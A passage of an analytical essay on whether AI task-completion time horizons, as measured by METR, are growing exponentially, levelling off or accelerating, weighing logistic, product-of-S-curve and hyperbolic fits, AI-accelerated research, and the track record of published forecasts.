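| Agent use per OpenAI researcher | Ratio, in dollars | Doubled about monthly, April to October 2026 | Measures demand, not capability |
| Success on OpenAI's research tasks | Ratio for tasks completed, only an order for ability | 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months | The mix of tasks may change |

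## Is AI capability growing exponentially, levelling off or speeding up?

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026. Researchers have fitted exponential, logistic and faster-than-exponential curves to these estimates. A logistic curve published in February 2026 implied a ceiling of about three and a half hours, which newer systems soon passed. Growth has been faster since 2024, but it isn't clear whether the doubling time will keep shrinking or has settled at a lower value.

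### An S-curve through 15 systems

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the release dates and 50% horizons of the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that the inflection point in its own logistic fit was far in the future.

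The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which doesn't minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair. By a rough calculation, an exponential fitted to minutes would have a mean squared error of about 100, which is much closer to the logistic's but still clearly worse.

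The choice between minutes and logarithms decides which systems matter. Suppose one curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of half a minute instead of the measured five, and another is 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in base-10 logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 0.5 minutes instead of 5 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 178 minutes instead of 162 | 262 | 0.0017 |

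The 10% error counts 13 times as much as the tenfold error when the curve is fitted to minutes, but the tenfold error counts almost 600 times as much when it is fitted to logarithms. Early systems can therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted to minutes, whereas fitting to logarithms gives the same percentage error equal weight for every system.

Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better than fitting minutes, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, a factor of about 2.2 either way. GPT-4's range is a factor of two either way, but that amounts to only a few minutes. Minimizing squared errors in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the systems whose horizons are least certain in minutes. Someone who considers systems from 2019 irrelevant to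 today's trend could leave them out and still fit logarithms to the rest.

### The ceiling and the systems that passed it

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from the horizons of models released on either side of the inflection date, 6 June. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 110. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

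A logistic curve with that ceiling and date, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has almost exactly the published error of 27, so it is probably close to the paper's curve. It also shows that the early systems had little effect on the fit. Before the curve bends, it doubles about every three months, much faster than horizons grew before 2024. Extended backwards, it puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds and GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second.

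METR objects that early data barely constrain a logistic curve's ceiling, and that such a curve fits poorly because growth hasn't slowed. The second objection is too strong, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits just as well as an exponential. But METR is right about the ceiling. Later in February, Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 17 days (400 hours), more than 100 times the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' fit.

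Later measurements also allow a direct test. The first is of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last system in the fit. The logistic curve gives about 2 hours 43 minutes for that date, but METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes on the same original tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR published its estimate in December 2025, before the paper came out.

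For the systems that followed, METR used its new set of tasks. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, lists most of the results:

| System | Released | 50% horizon, new tasks | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 5.8 hours | 3.2 to 14.3 hours |
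| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage, which is a generous adjustment, would lift it from 3.4 hours to 5.3. The first three systems in the table could still be below the adjusted ceiling, given their wide intervals. But the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is at or above it, and Claude Mythos Preview is at least three times as high as the adjusted ceiling. The ceiling was therefore wrong, although a much higher one is still possible.

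Ge and colleagues used their curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible. Their curve's ceiling turned out to be wrong, but that doesn't refute their broader point about fragility.

### Multiplying S-curves

Their second model has a more interesting explanation of why progress might look exponential and then stop. It splits an AI system's horizon into two parts:

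h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for systems that don't work through a problem before answering. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the sizes of the curves. Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved rapidly until further scaling became too expensive. Training for reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then kept the total rising.

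In an invented example, three technologies each multiply capability by up to 100. Each multiplier follows an S-curve that starts at 1, and the inflection points come in years 4, 8 and 12.

| Year | First technology | Second | Third | Product | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 11 | |
| 4 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 101 | 9.2-fold |
| 6 | 91 | 10 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 9.9-fold |
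| 8 | 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 9,900 | 9.9-fold |
| 10 | 100 | 91 | 10 | 90,900 | 9.2-fold |
| 12 | 100 | 99 | 50 | 500,000 | 5.5-fold |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 909,000 | 1.8-fold |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 990,000 | 1.1-fold |

For the first ten years, the product grows almost exponentially. It then flattens within about four years, because no fourth technology takes over. Its early growth doesn't show how many technologies are still to come.

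The growth is so steady because of the timing I chose for the example.

When the inflection points are four years apart, the product of the three S-curves is exactly one larger S-curve with a ceiling of a million. If the second technology arrived five years late, the total would be nearly flat for several years. The combined curve is part of Kurzweil's cascade if another technology follows, and Modis's larger S-curve if none does.

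Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler product of logistic curves, in which every factor starts near zero instead of at 1. A product's percentage growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and a logistic curve's growth rate only falls. If three equally steep curves level off one after another, their product grows at about three times the early rate of one curve, then twice that rate, then at that rate, and then stops growing. On a semi-logarithmic plot, this product bends downwards from the start, so it can't explain why horizons grew faster after 2024. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can explain this because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and stays there until developers introduce reasoning.

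The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. By then both curves had passed their inflection points, so neither factor could double again, and the total could rise less than fourfold.

Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at METR's original seven-month doubling time gives about six hours in July 2026. The model's ceiling would then be below 24 hours, and nearer 12 if base ability had mostly levelled off by then. The working-week tasks that METR reported in November are longer than either ceiling. The change of tasks could explain much of the gap between those tasks and the 24-hour ceiling, but probably not the gap with the 12-hour one. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update still found some capabilities improving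 exponentially.

The paper also compares versions of the model that use different curves. The version with two logistic curves had a mean squared error of 204, against 2,875 for the version with two exponentials. This isn't good evidence for S-curves, because Ge and colleagues fitted these versions to passes and fails on individual tasks and then judged them by errors in minutes. An exponential that slightly overestimates the newest systems gets a very large error by that measure.

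### Did base models stop improving?

OpenAI's published perplexity scores also suggest that base models levelled off. The scores measure how badly each model predicted text before any training in reasoning. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that there was little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. So most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, as Ge and colleagues supposed.

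But base models then started improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. This doesn't fit a single S-curve with an inflection point in 2024. OpenAI admits that it had little text for the test, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

Tests without written reasoning point the same way. The researchers who created the Think Fast tasks used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task AI systems could complete if they had to answer immediately. Their median forecast was that this task length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already estimates about 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is rough because the system solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes,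 exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

On METR's new tasks, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already reported a similar pattern on the original tasks, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, and may be hyperbolic.

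Errors in METR's human completion times probably don't explain the overall trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks with only estimated times. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

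The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, used a faster-than-exponential curve in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant doubling time. The formula reaches infinity after 40 months.

An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would only mean that the system's success no longer depended on task length. A person who can manage a two-year project may need few extra skills to manage a four-year one, so later doublings of the horizon could be easier than early ones. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

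In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Most of the faster growth came later, so that result doesn't settle the question now. A single change of pace can also make the average doubling time shrink. If horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and every three and a half months afterwards, the average would keep falling as new data came in, even though the current doubling time was constant. This explanation is consistent with Epoch AI's tests, in which two straight lines predicted slightly better than the accelerating curves.

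### AI that helps to build AI

There is a more direct reason to expect accelerating growth, which is that AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Whether this feedback speeds up growth depends on two opposing effects. Let S be the quality of AI software on some ratio scale, such as its efficiency. With the supply of computation held constant, a simple model is

(1/S) · dS/dt = a · S^(q − m)

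The left side is the percentage growth rate, and a is a constant. The exponent q measures how strongly better AI increases total research effort, and m measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If q equals m, growth is exponential. If q is larger, growth is faster than exponential, and if m is larger, the growth rate falls. With q − m = 0.5, for example, software that is four times as good has twice the growth rate.

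In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback into similar steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which Davidson thinks shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The finding also counts against the view that a shortage of computation for experiments would prevent extra labour from having much effect.

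He changed his view of the second step only slightly, because computing power could still become a bottleneck later. If gains from new algorithms depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, extra research labour may also achieve less once training runs stop growing. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the question.

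Anthropic's data can't yet distinguish a steady acceleration from a single jump. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The case for a continuing acceleration depends on the unreleased models, and even with them there is only one comparison between an earlier period and a later one. To estimate q − m, researchers would need to measure how the pace changes over several successive improvements and subtract the effect of extra computation and staff.

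### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

The essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that the faster growth since 2024 is probably temporary. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Developers had been using only a small part of their computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part very quickly without increasing their total computation as fast.

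That can't last long. Suppose a developer's total computation grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it but grows 20-fold a year. Its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would have to exceed 100% after three. Once reinforcement learning uses all the computation, it can grow only as fast as the total.

A temporary speed-up can still have a large effect. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven months, it ends up about ten times longer. If growth then returns to its old rate, the horizon stays ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, and reaches each later length about two years earlier.

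The essay predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. One reader thought the slowdown was already visible in the horizons for 80% success, and the data then available supported this. On METR's new tasks, these horizons rose from 30 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every eight months. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours, according to Naam. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time since o3 to about four months.

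Total computation can't keep growing at its recent rate either. It rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Another 16-fold rise would take annual spending on AI chips from $240 billion to almost $4 trillion, and one more after that would take it to about $60 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual economic output.

*METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computation and time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. If horizons kept following computation and spending stopped rising, computation would grow only as chips improved. Chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year, and at that rate the horizon would double about every 21 months. Growth could therefore slow sharply without the horizon approaching any ceiling, although better algorithms could make it faster than this.

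### How forecasts of the horizon have fared

Several people have published forecasts that can now be compared with METR's results:

| Forecast | Date made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, faster-than-exponential curve | April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 1 hour at the end of 2025, 4 hours in April 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November, on newer tasks |
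| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Slower growth in 2026–27 | Doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026 |
| Donahue | April 2026 | 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| Donahue | April 2026 | 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours for the same system | 4 hours |

At the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* curve was about four times too high, but only three months ahead of actual progress. By late 2026 it was further off, because it predicted that systems would be completing tasks that take people months. Naam adds that it overestimates the length of real research tasks at OpenAI and Google by more than 100 times, though *AI 2027* had predicted a gap between benchmarks and real work.

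Forecasters mostly overestimated AI progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over 2 hours that month. Cotra made forecasts in January 2026 and wrote within weeks that the ones for software already felt much too conservative. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

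Donahue's forecast also shows that a curve can fit existing data well and still predict poorly. Donahue fitted six types of curve to the horizons and combined benchmark scores of 19 systems. All six fitted well, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.98, but their predictions for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours. The cubic curve had the highest R² but gave the lowest prediction, which was less than half of METR's lower bound.

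A plain exponential forecast would have done well if it had used the recent growth rate. METR's original report suggested, based on only six systems, that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. Starting from o3's 92 minutes in April 2025, doubling every four months gives 41 hours in November 2026, almost exactly a working week, while doubling every seven months gives only 10 hours. But METR's suggested range gives anything from 21 to 124 hours, and the November figure comes from different tasks, so the close match is partly luck.
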